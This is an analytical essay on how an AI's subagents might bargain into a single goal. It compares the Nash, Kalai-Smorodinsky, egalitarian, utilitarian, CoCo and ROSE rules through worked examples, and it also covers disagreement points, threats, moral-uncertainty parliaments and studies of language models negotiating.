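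The critic also pointed out that some useful agents have no subagents at all, such as a simple chess program that searches possible moves and scores positions. Ngo accepts that the division into subagents ends at parts with a very narrow task, such as picking up a cup within the next second, and he is happy to describe these as utility maximizers. He thinks larger agents need a coalition because they have to keep learning new concepts. Their subagents may understand the world in such different terms that no single framework captures what they all know. If one comes up with a clever plan, another should be able to object that plans of this sort usually fail, even if it can't find the flaw.

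An agent that planned well enough wouldn't need such warnings. The chess program Stockfish will make moves that break every rule of thumb when it has calculated far enough ahead to predict reliably that they work. Ngo agrees that coalitions and single maximizers converge as agents approach perfect planning, but he expects this only when an agent can plan in the real world as precisely as Stockfish plans in chess, which he puts well beyond superintelligence. Soares expects subagents to merge much earlier, once they are clever enough to notice gains they could share.

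## How the choice of bargaining solution changes the unified goal

Even if subagents notice every gain they could share and trust each other to keep a deal, they still have to agree on one point of the Pareto frontier. If they then merge, that point determines each subagent's weight in the merged utility function.

The frontier for plans P, Q and R has a corner at Q, and different bargaining solutions often land on the same corner. A smoother example separates them. Suppose A and B have to divide the agent's working time between two projects. A's utility, a, is the square root of the share of time that A's project gets, so the first hours matter most to A. B's utility, b, is twice the share that B's project gets. Without an agreement the agent does nothing, and both get 0. The frontier is then

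b = 2(1 − a²),

and it runs from (0, 2), where B gets all the time, to (1, 0), where A does.

### Four rules, four goals

The utilitarian rule picks the outcome that maximizes a + b. The sum along the frontier is a + 2(1 − a²), which peaks at a = 0.25.

The Nash rule picks the outcome with the largest product of the two subagents' gains over the disagreement point. That point is (0, 0) here, so the product is ab = 2a(1 − a²), which peaks at a = 1/√3, or about 0.577. With two equally weighted subagents, Garrabrant's geometric average gives the same outcome.

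The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule starts from the most each subagent could get while the other does no worse than without a deal, which is 1 for A and 2 for B. The rule gives both the same fraction of their maximum, as large as possible, so b = 2a and a is about 0.618.

The egalitarian rule gives both subagents the same gain, again as large as possible. Setting a = b gives about 0.781 each. *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations* (Kalai, 1977) introduced a family of rules that each keep the gains in a fixed ratio, such as 1 to 1 or 1 to 2. The egalitarian rule is the 1 to 1 case.

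| Rule | A's utility | B's utility | A's share of the time | A's weight if B's is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.25 | 1.875 | 6% | 1 |
| Nash | 0.577 | 1.333 | 33% | 2.31 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 0.618 | 1.236 | 38% | 2.47 |
| Egalitarian | 0.781 | 0.781 | 61% | 3.12 |

The last column comes from the slope of the frontier. At any point on it, a tiny increase in A's utility lowers B's by 4a times as much. A weighted sum of the two utilities can be at its maximum there only if this trade leaves the sum unchanged, so A's weight must be 4a times B's.

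These weights still affect the merged agent's choices after it has divided its time. Suppose it can later raise A's utility by 0.1 while lowering B's by 0.24. An agent with the utilitarian or Nash weights declines, and an agent with either of the other two sets of weights accepts. The four bargaining solutions produce agents with different goals from the same pair of subagents, with the same options and disagreement point.

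### The axioms behind the rules

Economists usually defend a bargaining solution by listing properties that a good rule should have and proving that only one rule has them all. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, began this approach with four axioms:

- Pareto optimality: the outcome is on the Pareto frontier.
- Symmetry: if swapping the two parties leaves the problem unchanged, they get equal utilities.
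- Scale invariance: a new zero point or unit for one party's utility doesn't change what actually happens.
- Contraction independence: removing options that the rule did not choose doesn't change its choice. (Nash's axiom is better known as the independence of irrelevant alternatives, and has no connection with the independence axiom for gambles.)

Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, gives a short proof that only the Nash rule satisfies all four, and it is easy to follow with A and B:

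1. Multiply A's utilities by √3 and B's by 3/4. The Nash outcome moves to (1, 1), and the frontier becomes b = 1.5 − 0.5a².
2. The frontier now lies below the line a + b = 2, except at (1, 1), where it touches it.
3. Add every outcome below that line to the feasible set. The enlarged problem is symmetric, so by the first two axioms the rule must choose (1, 1).
4. Take the added outcomes away again. By contraction independence, the rule still chooses (1, 1).
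5. Return to the original units. By scale invariance, the choice becomes (0.577, 1.333).

Most of the controversy is about contraction independence. In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) kept the other three axioms and replaced this one with individual monotonicity, which requires that a party not end up worse off when new options appear and the other party's best possible outcome stays the same.

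The Nash rule violates this. Suppose A and B discover a new way of working that would give A 1 and B 1.2. It leaves their best possible outcomes at 1 and 2, so by individual monotonicity neither of them should lose from the discovery:

| Rule | B's utility before | B's utility after | A's utility after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 1.875 | 1.2 | 1 |
| Nash | 1.333 | 1.2 | 1 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 1.236 | 1.449 | 0.724 |
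| Egalitarian | 0.781 | 1 | 1 |

Under the first two rules, B loses from the discovery, so a subagent in B's position would have a reason not to reveal it. An agent that relies on its subagents to come up with plans would do better with one of the other two rules.

The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule has the opposite weakness. Suppose the agent can't give A's project more than 49% of its time. A was going to get 38%, so the limit doesn't rule out the split the subagents would have chosen. But it lowers A's best possible utility from 1 to 0.7, and the rule then cuts A's share to 26%, while the Nash rule still gives A a third.

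The egalitarian rule satisfies contraction independence and a stronger form of monotonicity, in which no party loses when options are added. It does so by dropping scale invariance. It can also leave gains unclaimed. In the table, it selects (1, 1) although B could get 1.2 at no loss to A. Kalai also derived the proportional rules from a property about bargaining in steps.

| Property | Utilitarian | Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky | Egalitarian |
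|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto optimality | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not always |
| Scale invariance | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Contraction independence | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Individual monotonicity | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Depends on the disagreement point | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

No rule that treats the parties symmetrically can have "yes" in the first four rows, because the Nash rule is the only candidate with contraction independence and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule is the only one with monotonicity. Many other rules lie between these two. Rachmilevitch, in *Bridging the Gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions*, describes a family, due to Joel Sobel, that rescales utilities so that each party's best is 1 and then maximizes a kind of average. With an ordinary average, A gets 25% of the time. As the average emphasizes whoever is doing worse more strongly, A's share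 rises through the Nash rule's 33% towards the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule's 38%. *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives* (2025) derives other intermediate rules by relaxing Nash's disputed axiom. So even someone who insists on the three uncontroversial axioms has a continuum of goals to choose from.

### Changing B's units

Dividing all of B's utilities by two leaves B's preferences unchanged and makes the frontier b = 1 − a². Kıbrıs works through this version as a negotiation over tariffs between the European Union and a country that wants to join.

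| Rule | A's share of the time before | A's share after |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 6% | 25% |
| Nash | 33% | 33% |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 38% | 38% |
| Egalitarian | 61% | 38% |

Writing B's preferences down differently gives A's project four times as much time under the utilitarian rule, but reduces its time by more than a third under the egalitarian rule. Pivato (2009), in *Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution*, points out that parties could manipulate the utilitarian rule just by rescaling the utilities they report.

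The two rules make sense only if a unit of A's utility is worth a definite amount of B's. With people, willingness to pay sometimes provides a common scale. *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Rachmilevitch, 2012) describes a division throughout bargaining theory between authors who treat utilities as comparable in this way and those who treat the numbers as meaningless beyond each party's own preferences. The second view usually fits subagents better. As Leonetti's result showed, we can't infer from an agent's preferences how its subagents' units compare, and Harsanyi's theorem leaves the weights open for the same reason.

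If the subagents divided a shared resource such as working time instead of money, equal shares wouldn't give them equal utility, because A gets less out of each additional hour and B doesn't. An even split would give A a utility of 0.707 and B a utility of 1. The resulting weight for A would be 2.83, which differs from the four earlier answers.

### Where the Nash rule gets its exchange rate

The Nash rule doesn't depend on the units, but it still sets an exchange rate between the utilities, which it derives from the available options. If we multiply B's utilities by 0.433, the Nash outcome becomes (0.577, 0.577), which is both the egalitarian and the utilitarian outcome. Rachmilevitch credits John Harsanyi with the first proof that such a rescaling always exists. Shapley (1967), in *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games*, required any acceptable outcome to be both equitable and efficient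 on some scale.

This is an elegant answer for a single bargain, but the exchange rate changes with the options. Suppose A and B also have to divide the agent's memory. Each subagent values all of the memory at 1 and a smaller share proportionally less, and adds this utility to its utility from time. If they bargain over memory alone, they split it evenly, which implies equal weights, whereas their bargain over time alone gave A a weight of 2.31.

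An agent that kept both agreements would waste resources. A would have 1.08 in total and B 1.83, but both would do better if A took all the memory and only 4% of the time, which would give A 1.2 and B 1.92. If they bargain over memory and time together, the Nash rule gives A all the memory and 11% of the time, with a weight of 1.33. The merged agent's goal would therefore depend on which choices the two subagents were considering when they merged. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, discuss a version of this difficulty as "the problem of small worlds".

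The outcome under the Nash rule also depends on each subagent's attitude to risk. A would rather have half the time for certain than a coin toss for all of it, while B is indifferent between the two. If A were also indifferent, the Nash rule would split the time evenly. A's risk aversion reduces its share from a half to a third, even though the agreement involves no gamble. Kıbrıs reports the general result that, under both the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules, a party does better when its opponent is more averse to risk.

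So A has a reason to understate its risk aversion. When parties divide a single good by the Nash rule and can misreport their risk aversion, each does best to report as little of it as possible, and they end up with equal shares. Nash avoided this problem by assuming that each party fully knows the other's preferences. Subagents of one AI might come closer to full knowledge than people do, but if they can't see each other's preferences, the implied weight for A is 2.83 instead of 2.31.

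### When only rankings are known

All four rules depend on how strongly each subagent prefers one outcome to another, as measured by the gambles it would accept. Wentworth and Lorell's pizza contract didn't require this information, which raises the question of whether subagents could also pick a point on the frontier using rankings alone.

Lloyd Shapley showed in 1969 that no acceptable bargaining rule for two parties can use only their rankings of outcomes if they have a continuous range of options. We can show this by replacing A's utility a with a² and B's utility b with 2b − b²/2. Both changes preserve the order of outcomes, so they make no difference to a rule that uses only rankings. They also map the frontier onto itself. For example, the outcome (0.5, 1.5) becomes (0.25, 1.875), which is on the same curve.

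The bargaining problem is therefore identical before and after the change, so the rule must give the same pair of numbers, (a, b), both times. It must also select the same real outcome, with its numbers relabelled. Both conditions hold only if the relabelling leaves a and b unchanged. That requires a = a², so a is 0 or 1, and b = 2b − b²/2, so b is 0 or 2. Since (1, 2) isn't feasible, the only possible results are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2). The rule must therefore either leave both subagents without a deal or give one of them everything.

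Safra and Samet, in *An Ordinal Solution to Bargaining Problems with Many Players*, confirm this reading of Shapley's theorem and show that the theorem applies only to two parties. Shapley had found an efficient and symmetric rule for three parties that uses only the parties' rankings of outcomes, and Safra and Samet extended it to any larger number. O'Neill, Samet and colleagues (2004), in *Bargaining with an agenda*, showed that two parties can also avoid the result by bargaining over a series of issues in very small steps.

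If the number of options is finite, the subagents can also use a rule based on rankings. For instance, A and B could look at the worse of the two ranks they give each plan and choose the plan for which that rank is best. Among P, Q and R this is Q, which both rank second. But the choice depends on how finely the options are divided. If the list also included two variants of P, each slightly worse for A and slightly better for B than the one before, Q would drop to fourth place for A. The rule would then choose the second variant, which both subagents rank third, even though it is almost the same as P.

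### Subagents with gaps of their own

Nash's first assumption was that each party has complete preferences. A subagent with preferential gaps doesn't, so it has no single utility function to put into the formula. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt had the same problem with moral theories that don't fit expected utility theory, and wrote that they didn't know how to adapt bargaining theory to include them.

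One response is to split the subagent further. If its preferences satisfy the conditions that Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok used, it behaves like a committee whose members each have a utility function, and these members could join the bargaining. But then the result can depend on how many members there are. Suppose B consists of two members who both want time for B's project as much as B did, and disagree only about other things. With three parties, the Nash rule cuts A's share of the time from a third to a fifth, and the utilitarian rule cuts it from 6% to less than 2%. The other two rules only compare how well each party does, so adding a second party with the same interest doesn't change A's share.

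Greaves and Cotton-Barratt avoid this effect by giving each party a bargaining power and raising its gain to that power before multiplying the gains. If A has a power of ½ and the two halves of B have ¼ each, A gets a third of the time again. These weighted versions of the Nash rule satisfy all of Nash's axioms except symmetry, but they need the powers as inputs. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt can use the agent's confidence in each moral theory, but an agent's choices don't reveal how many subagents it has, let alone how much power each holds.

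### When the rule hardly matters

Some sets of options make the choice of rule much less important. Suppose A and B can use lotteries over three options:

| Option | A's utility | B's utility | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Middle | 0.8 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 1.28 |
| Last | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The utilitarian rule chooses the middle option because it has the largest sum of utilities, and the Nash rule chooses it because it has the largest product. No lottery beats it on either measure. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule also chooses it, because it gives each subagent the same share of its best outcome, 80%. The egalitarian rule chooses a lottery that gives the middle option with probability 5/9 and the first option with probability 4/9, so that both subagents expect a utility of 0.889. If we halve B's utilities, the middle option gives both subagents 0.8, and the egalitarian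 rule chooses it too.

The units matter less here because the compromise is so good. With A's weight at 1, the merged agent picks the middle option for any weight on B between 0.125 and 2, a sixteenfold range, whereas the range for plan Q was only 4/3 to 2. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use a similar example with options worth (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (0, 1), where the Nash rule selects the middle one as long as neither party has more than 70% of the bargaining power.

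However, bargaining solutions that select the same option can still produce different goals. An agent that gives B a weight of 0.2 and one that gives B a weight of 1.5 both choose the middle option today, but they may do opposite things when there is no good compromise. Knowing that an AI's subagents have such a compromise may be enough to predict its behaviour in familiar situations, but predicting what it would do with new options requires knowing the weights.

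The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules also stay fairly close to each other in general. Rachmilevitch notes that both always give each of two parties at least half of its best possible gain. When A and B divide their time, A therefore gets between 25% and 50% of it. The utilitarian result (6%) and the egalitarian result (61%) fall outside that range. If the frontier is a straight line, the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules give the same result, and each party gets exactly half of its best possible gain.

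### What could make one rule apply inside a mind

Kıbrıs distinguishes two ways to read a bargaining rule, as a description of what negotiators will do or as advice to an arbitrator. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt take the second. They call talk of moral theories bargaining "only metaphorical" and judge rules by whether they give sensible advice. They tentatively conclude that the Nash rule does worse than at least one version of maximizing a weighted sum. A developer who built the subagents could also choose a rule for its results. But if nobody designed the AI this way, we need the descriptive reading to predict what it would come to want, and something in the AI must make it behave as the rule describes.

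The bargaining procedure could determine which rule the subagents follow. In a model by Ariel Rubinstein, two parties take turns proposing a division, and delay makes every division worth less to them. As they become more patient, the result approaches the Nash outcome. This is the best-known argument for expecting the Nash rule in practice. But other procedures lead to other rules, and Hervé Moulin designed one that leads to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. There is no obvious reason why the parts of a neural network would make alternating offers, so we would still need to know which procedure they follow.

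In *On bargaining norms as solutions to cost–minimization problems*, Tatur (2024) asks instead which outcomes a society could most easily maintain as a norm if its members can break it at a cost. The answer is the Nash rule, the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, an equal split of money, or something else, depending on how these costs work. This seems closer to the situation of subagents, since each might be able to seize control for a while. It suggests that the rule depends on the AI's architecture, for instance on how much a subagent harms its own aims by overriding another.

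Observing how the agent spends its time may not reveal which bargaining rule its subagents follow. If it spends 61% of its time on subagent A's project, the subagents may be following the egalitarian rule or a weighted Nash rule in which A has 76% of the bargaining power.

The view that subagents merge depends the most on bargaining theory. To end up with one goal, the subagents have to strike a single bargain that covers every choice they care about, and something must determine which bargaining rule they use. Soares suggests that their sense of fairness determines it, but this is compatible with all four rules, because each expresses some idea of fairness.

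Thornley and Petersen don't need a bargaining solution. An agent that follows their rules can pick any plan that no other plan beats, and nothing in its preferences favours 6% over 61%. The lack of an exchange rate between subagents supports their position, because it leaves no hidden fact about which plan is better. But a bargaining rule also breaks deadlocks, and adding one could turn the agent into an ordinary utility maximizer.

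Ngo's coalition doesn't need fixed weights, but its procedures still favour some outcomes over others. With equal shares, a random ballot over the agent's time gives each subagent half of its best possible payoff, 0.5 for A and 1 for B. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules both give each subagent more than this, so the subagents have a reason to look for a better procedure, but they may disagree about which one to adopt.

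Eric van Damme studied a game in which each party names a bargaining rule. If the rules conflict, neither party can get more than its own rule gave it, and both rules are applied again to the remaining options. Suppose A names the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule and B names the Nash rule. A's rule first gives it 0.618, then 0.597, then 0.587, falling towards the 0.577 that B's rule gives A every time. For a large class of rules, the only equilibrium is for both parties to name the Nash rule.

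This is the closest that bargaining theory comes to the convergence Ngo hopes for, but the game favours the Nash rule because it resolves each conflict by deleting options. The Nash rule satisfies contraction independence, which means that deleting options it did not select leaves its choice unchanged. Subagents that resolved their conflicts in another way might converge on a different rule or fail to converge at all.

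## What each subagent gets if no agreement is reached

The Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky and egalitarian rules all measure a subagent's gain from the disagreement point. When A and B divided the agent's working time, that point was (0, 0). Suppose they keep the same frontier, b = 2(1 − a²), and the Nash rule, but would get something else without a deal:

| What the agent does without a deal | Disagreement point | A's utility | B's utility | A's share of the time | A's weight if B's is 1 |
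|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (0, 0) | 0.577 | 1.333 | 33% | 2.31 |
| Spends 9% of its time on A's project, otherwise idles | (0.3, 0) | 0.686 | 1.059 | 47% | 2.74 |
| Spends half its time on B's project, otherwise idles | (0, 1) | 0.408 | 1.667 | 17% | 1.63 |
| Tosses a coin over who decides | (0.5, 1) | 0.608 | 1.262 | 37% | 2.43 |

Replacing the Nash rule with the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule raises A's share of the time only from 33% to 38%, whereas changing the disagreement point under the Nash rule moves it between 17% and 47%. Across the same four disagreement points, A's share ranges from 19% to 48% under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule and from 25% to 72% under the egalitarian rule. The utilitarian rule doesn't use the disagreement point, so it always gives A 6%.

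Under the Nash rule, A's weight relative to B's is B's gain divided by A's gain. The rule picks the outcome that maximizes the product of their gains, and at that outcome a tiny trade between the two leaves the product unchanged. If B gains 2.31 times as much as A, a small increase for A offsets a loss 2.31 times as large for B. So a subagent gets better terms when it has less to gain from a deal.

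A subagent's fallback is what it would get without a deal, and the outcome depends on how the two fallbacks compare with each other. Both subagents have a better fallback at (0.3, 0.69) than at (0, 0), but the Nash rule picks the same outcome from either point because 0.69 is about 2.31 times 0.3.

When the fallbacks are better, the subagents have less to bargain over, and the choice of bargaining rule matters less. With the coin toss as the disagreement point, the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules both give A 37% of the time, and the egalitarian rule gives it 42%. With (0, 0) as the disagreement point, the figures were 33%, 38% and 61% respectively. If the disagreement point is on the frontier, all three rules select it, so any outcome on the frontier can result from some choice of fallbacks.

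### What disagreement could mean inside one system

When the sale of a house falls through, the seller keeps the house and the buyer keeps the money. Subagents can't separate like this, because the agent still does something (or nothing) as a whole.

If the agent acts only on plans that every subagent has approved, it does nothing when they disagree. This inaction probably wouldn't last in an AI that people use, since its operators would restart or retrain it. Each subagent's fallback would then be whatever it expected to happen after the restart or retraining.

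If a routine keeps running until the subagents agree to change it, as in Wentworth's pizza committee, the current habit continues when they fail to agree. If control of the next action depends on noise or on which subagent reacts first, failing to agree leaves a random subagent in charge.

If the subagents can undo each other's work, disagreement can also mean mutual obstruction, which may be worse than inaction. For example, if B could wreck something A already has, a conflict might leave A at −0.5 and B at 0. The Nash rule would then give A's project only 19% of the time.

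To tell which of these applies, we would need to know what the system does while a conflict is unresolved. It might stop, carry on as before, switch unpredictably between aims, or undo its own work. Researchers could observe this by giving the system new conflicts and too little time to settle them. A system that has already settled its conflicts may show no trace of its fallback.

The right disagreement point also depends on why the subagents want to settle. In 1986, the economists Ken Binmore, Ariel Rubinstein and Asher Wolinsky compared two versions of Rubinstein's model of alternating offers. If the parties dislike delay, the disagreement point should be what they get while the dispute lasts, but if they fear that talks will break down for good, it should be what they would get after the breakdown. So if stalling only wastes the subagents' time, their disagreement point may be inaction,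 while if they expect stalling to trigger retraining, it may be what each would get after retraining.

A and B may not know which of the two habits in the table will determine their fallback. Suppose the habits are equally likely. If A and B settle now, using the average of the two fallback points, A gets 0.552 and B gets 1.389. If they wait to find out which habit applies, they get 0.547 and 1.363 on average, so both have a reason to settle early. Not every bargaining rule always rewards early settlement. *Individual disagreement point concavity and the bargaining problem* (Bossert and Peters, 2022) uses a weakened version of this property to characterize Kalai's proportional rules.

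### Bargaining between moral theories

A person torn between ethical theories faces the same problem. For Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, who base each theory's bargaining power on the person's credence in it (their confidence that it is true), there is no obvious fact about what would happen if utilitarianism and common-sense morality failed to agree. They therefore look for a disagreement point that leads to sensible advice, and consider three candidates:

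- Each theory gets its worst available result, a combination they call the anti-utopia point.
- A lottery picks one theory to decide, with chances equal to the person's credences.
- Something outside the bargain determines the fallback, such as doing nothing or doing whatever is best on non-moral grounds.

The anti-utopia point raises the question of which options count as available. In one of their examples, Abdullah has to choose between four grant applications and is unsure whether animals matter morally:

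| Application | Value if all sentient creatures matter | Value if only humans matter |
|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers to poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease that affects humans and some animals | 15 | 9 |
| Injecting rats with random chemicals to study migraine | −50 | 0 |

Suppose Abdullah finds the two theories equally likely. If we ignore the rat experiment, the theories' worst results are 10 and 0. Eradicating the disease then has the largest product of gains, 5 × 9 = 45, and gets the grant. If we include it, the worst results are −50 and 0, and cash transfers win with 60 × 10 = 600 against 65 × 9 = 585 for eradicating the disease. So an application that nobody would fund changes which of the others gets the money. To avoid this, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest taking the worst results only from options on the Pareto frontier.

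The disagreement point can also lead to the option favoured by a theory the person almost certainly rejects. Suppose a person has 99% credence in a theory that favours the first of two options, and 1% credence in a theory that favours the second. Suppose also that disagreement is no worse than losing the choice for the 1% theory, but is worse than losing for the 99% theory, by more than 99 times the difference in value that theory assigns to the two options. The Nash rule then selects the second option.

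Another objection concerns people who split their donations between causes because they are unsure which matters more. If each theory's fallback is its worst result, the Nash rule supports splitting the money in proportion to credence. But if the value of a donation is proportional to its size, a weighted coin toss for the whole sum does equally well under the rule. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who like to split their donations would be equally happy with the toss. In the abstract of the published version, they drop their earlier preference for a weighted sum and call it an open question which approach is better.

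*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) gives each theory delegates in proportion to the person's credence in it. The delegates can trade votes and propose compromises, and then a random ballot decides between the options. Ngo also favours this lottery over votes. A faction that rejects every deal still has its share of the lottery, so the lottery is the disagreement point. With equal numbers of delegates, A and B would bargain from (0.5, 1), as in the last row of the table of disagreement points. If A had only a quarter of the delegates, the disagreement point would be (0.25, 1.5), and the Nash rule would give A 15% of the time.

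Newberry and Ord give the example of Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. Of the 100 delegates in her parliament, 40 care only about human welfare and want the pie, which Kira would enjoy most. Another 30 also care about vertebrates, 10 care about all animals, and 20 represent a ban on pork. Newberry and Ord expect the parliament to choose the curry, because nobody strongly objects to it and many delegates want to avoid the risk that one of the other dishes wins.

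A real lottery could occasionally select an option that almost everyone opposes. So Newberry and Ord have the delegates bargain as if there will be a lottery, but the option with the most votes wins. They admit that real parliamentarians would eventually notice the deception. Subagents that noticed it would bargain from a different disagreement point. If A had 51% of the votes, its fallback would be all of the agent's time, and it would have no reason to offer B anything.

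In *Wheeling and dealing*, Plant (2022) gives each theory a share of the person's resources in proportion to their credence in it, so a theory that makes no deal can still spend its own share. In an example from the Happier Lives Institute's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, a donor is unsure whether to support global health or the future, and one plausible answer is to give 60% of her donations to global health charities. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant write in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* that philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars in roughly this way, although no earlier theory of moral uncertainty supported it.

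If A and B each own half of the agent's time, their fallbacks are 0.707 and 1. This split is already on the frontier, so they can't both gain by bargaining over time alone, but they may gain by trading time for memory. Suppose each also owns half of the agent's memory and values memory as before (1 for all of it). Without a trade, A's total is 1.21 and B's is 1.5. Under the Nash rule, A would take all the memory and keep only 13% of the time, which gives A 1.37 and B 1.73.

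One commenter objected that Plant assumes credence should determine each theory's share of resources, when a theory of moral uncertainty should derive this. The open questions in *Wheeling and dealing* include how many decisions one bargain should cover and whether uncertainty about how to handle moral uncertainty leads to an infinite regress.

A developer could set the disagreement point by controlling what an AI does by default. This would influence the agreement the subagents reach without changing any of their preferences. If the developer doesn't set it, the disagreement point may be one that nobody would have chosen.

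### Threats

If a subagent can influence what happens without a deal, it has a reason to make that outcome worse for the other side. *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) quotes John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's distinction between fixed and variable threats. Threats are fixed when the situation alone determines what each party gets if talks fail, and variable when the parties choose how they would retaliate and commit to doing so.

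Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended his theory to variable threats. Each party first commits to what it will do if there is no agreement. The two threats determine the disagreement point, and the parties then bargain from that point by the Nash rule. Each party chooses its threat for its effect on the deal, even if carrying it out would lower that party's own utility. For example, starting from (0, 0), A gains from any small threat that would lower B's utility by more than 2.31 times the amount it would lower A's.

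Threats are easiest to analyse when the parties can transfer something they value equally to each other. Nash, Selten and the mathematician Howard Raiffa proposed different solutions for games with threats, but Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, point out that these are all the same when such transfers are possible. They call this shared solution the cooperative-competitive value, or CoCo value.

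Suppose A and B can pay each other in spare computing time, and each can either work on a shared task or obstruct it:

| | B works | B obstructs |
|---|---|---|
| A works | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 2 |
| A obstructs | A gets 2, B gets −1 | A gets 0, B gets −2 |

The cooperative part of the CoCo value gives each subagent half of the best joint total, which is 6, so each starts with 3. The competitive part comes from an imaginary contest in which each tries to maximize half its lead over the other. Both obstruct in this contest, which leaves A with 0 and B with −2. The competitive value is half of A's lead of 2, or 1. A therefore gets 3 + 1 = 4 and B gets 3 − 1 = 2. To reach this split, both work and B transfers 1 to A.

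Without threats, both subagents would still have worked, because each does better by working whatever the other does. A gets the extra payment only because its obstruction would lower B's payoff by 4 and its own by 1, while B's obstruction would lower A's payoff by 2 and its own by 1. If A found a way to obstruct that lowered B's payoff by 40 instead of 4, A would get 22 and B would get −16. One of Kalai and Kalai's axioms requires that giving a party another option never lower that party's value. This encourages parties to reveal useful options, but the CoCo value also rewards them for developing harmful ones.

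A's threat to obstruct works only if A can commit to carrying it out, even though doing so would make A worse off. Sophisticated subagents may find this hard, because each can predict that the other would back down. A crude subagent that disrupts every plan it dislikes doesn't have this problem, so it could get better terms than a sophisticated one.

### What the ROSE value changes

A newer proposal, the ROSE value, tries to remove the reward for making threats. The name stands for random-order surplus extraction. With two parties who can pay each other, it works as follows:

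1. A coin toss decides who goes first.
2. The first party chooses an action, on the assumption that the other will simply do what is best for itself in response.
3. The first party pays the other just enough to cooperate instead, and keeps the rest of the gain. It chooses the action that makes this amount as large as possible.
4. The second party gets whatever remains of the best joint total.
5. Each party's ROSE value is its average over the two possible orders.

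If A goes first and works, B would get 3 by working too. The joint total is 6, so A can keep 3. If A obstructs instead, B can get at most −1 and the joint total is 1, so A can keep only 2. A therefore prefers to work. The same holds for B when it goes first, so the ROSE value gives each subagent 3. This doesn't change if A's obstruction lowers B's payoff by 40, because the joint total and what B could get on its own both fall by the same amount.

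Conditional threats still work to some extent. Suppose B can also give in, which gives A 5 and B 0 if A works, and suppose A finds a way to obstruct only if B refuses. If A goes first, it can now secure 5, and the ROSE value becomes 4 for A and 2 for B. But making the punishment ten times as harsh gains A nothing more, because A's advantage depends on how much it gets when B gives in.

The ROSE approach also leads to a bargaining rule that works without side payments. When A and B divide the agent's time and both have a fallback of 0, this rule gives A 44% of the time. If B could reduce A's fallback to −0.5, the Nash rule would cut A's share from 33% to 19%, but A's share under the ROSE rule would stay at 44%. Under the ROSE rule, a fallback matters only if it limits how much the other party can demand. For example, if A's fallback is 0.3 and B's is 0, B can't demand all of the time because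 A would rather walk away, so A's share rises to 50%.

Every outcome that the ROSE rule selects is at least as good for both parties as a coin toss over who decides. In some bargaining problems the rule selects several outcomes, and the parties then need another way to choose between them. The rule's inventor proved that it resists unconditional threats, but left open whether any rule could resist conditional ones.

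Subagents also need a way to respond when they disagree about what is fair. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI alignment and decision theory, suggested accepting an unfair offer only some of the time, so that the other party gains nothing by making it. Suppose A insists on the Kalai-Smorodinsky outcome, which gives it 0.618, but B thinks the fair outcome is the Nash outcome, which gives A 0.577. B can accept A's offer with a probability just below 93% and otherwise refuse. A's expected payoff is then slightly less than 0.577, so A would have done better to accept the Nash outcome. B's expected payoff is about 1.15, compared with 1.33 under the Nash outcome, but B would get nothing by always refusing.

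### Unequal bargaining skill

Nash assumed in 1950 that the two parties were equally skilled at bargaining, but the weighted version of his rule can represent a difference in skill. With a disagreement point of (0, 0), giving A three times as much bargaining power as B would raise A's share of the time from 33% to 60%. The rule doesn't explain where this difference comes from, but experiments on language models offer some evidence about possible sources.

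In *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, Zhang, Chen and colleagues ran over 5,000 negotiation games with more than 30 models. The models allocated items, negotiated treaties and set a shared budget. The researchers measured capability partly by a rating based on people's votes between models' answers. More capable models produced larger joint gains but also took more from weaker opponents. Differences in capability affected the results less in treaty negotiations. Letting models reason for longer did not reliably help them bargain.

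*The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) found that in simulated consumer purchases, larger models negotiated bigger discounts as buyers and higher profits as sellers. But *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) found that when models from different companies bargained, the company behind a model could matter as much as the model's capability. How a model divided the gains with a copy of itself didn't reliably predict how it would fare against another model.

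In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), models often worked out the other side's preferences early and accurately but failed to use this knowledge to trade concessions. Opening offers strongly influenced the outcome instead. So even if subagents could read each other's preferences perfectly, they might not find the deals that bargaining theory predicts.

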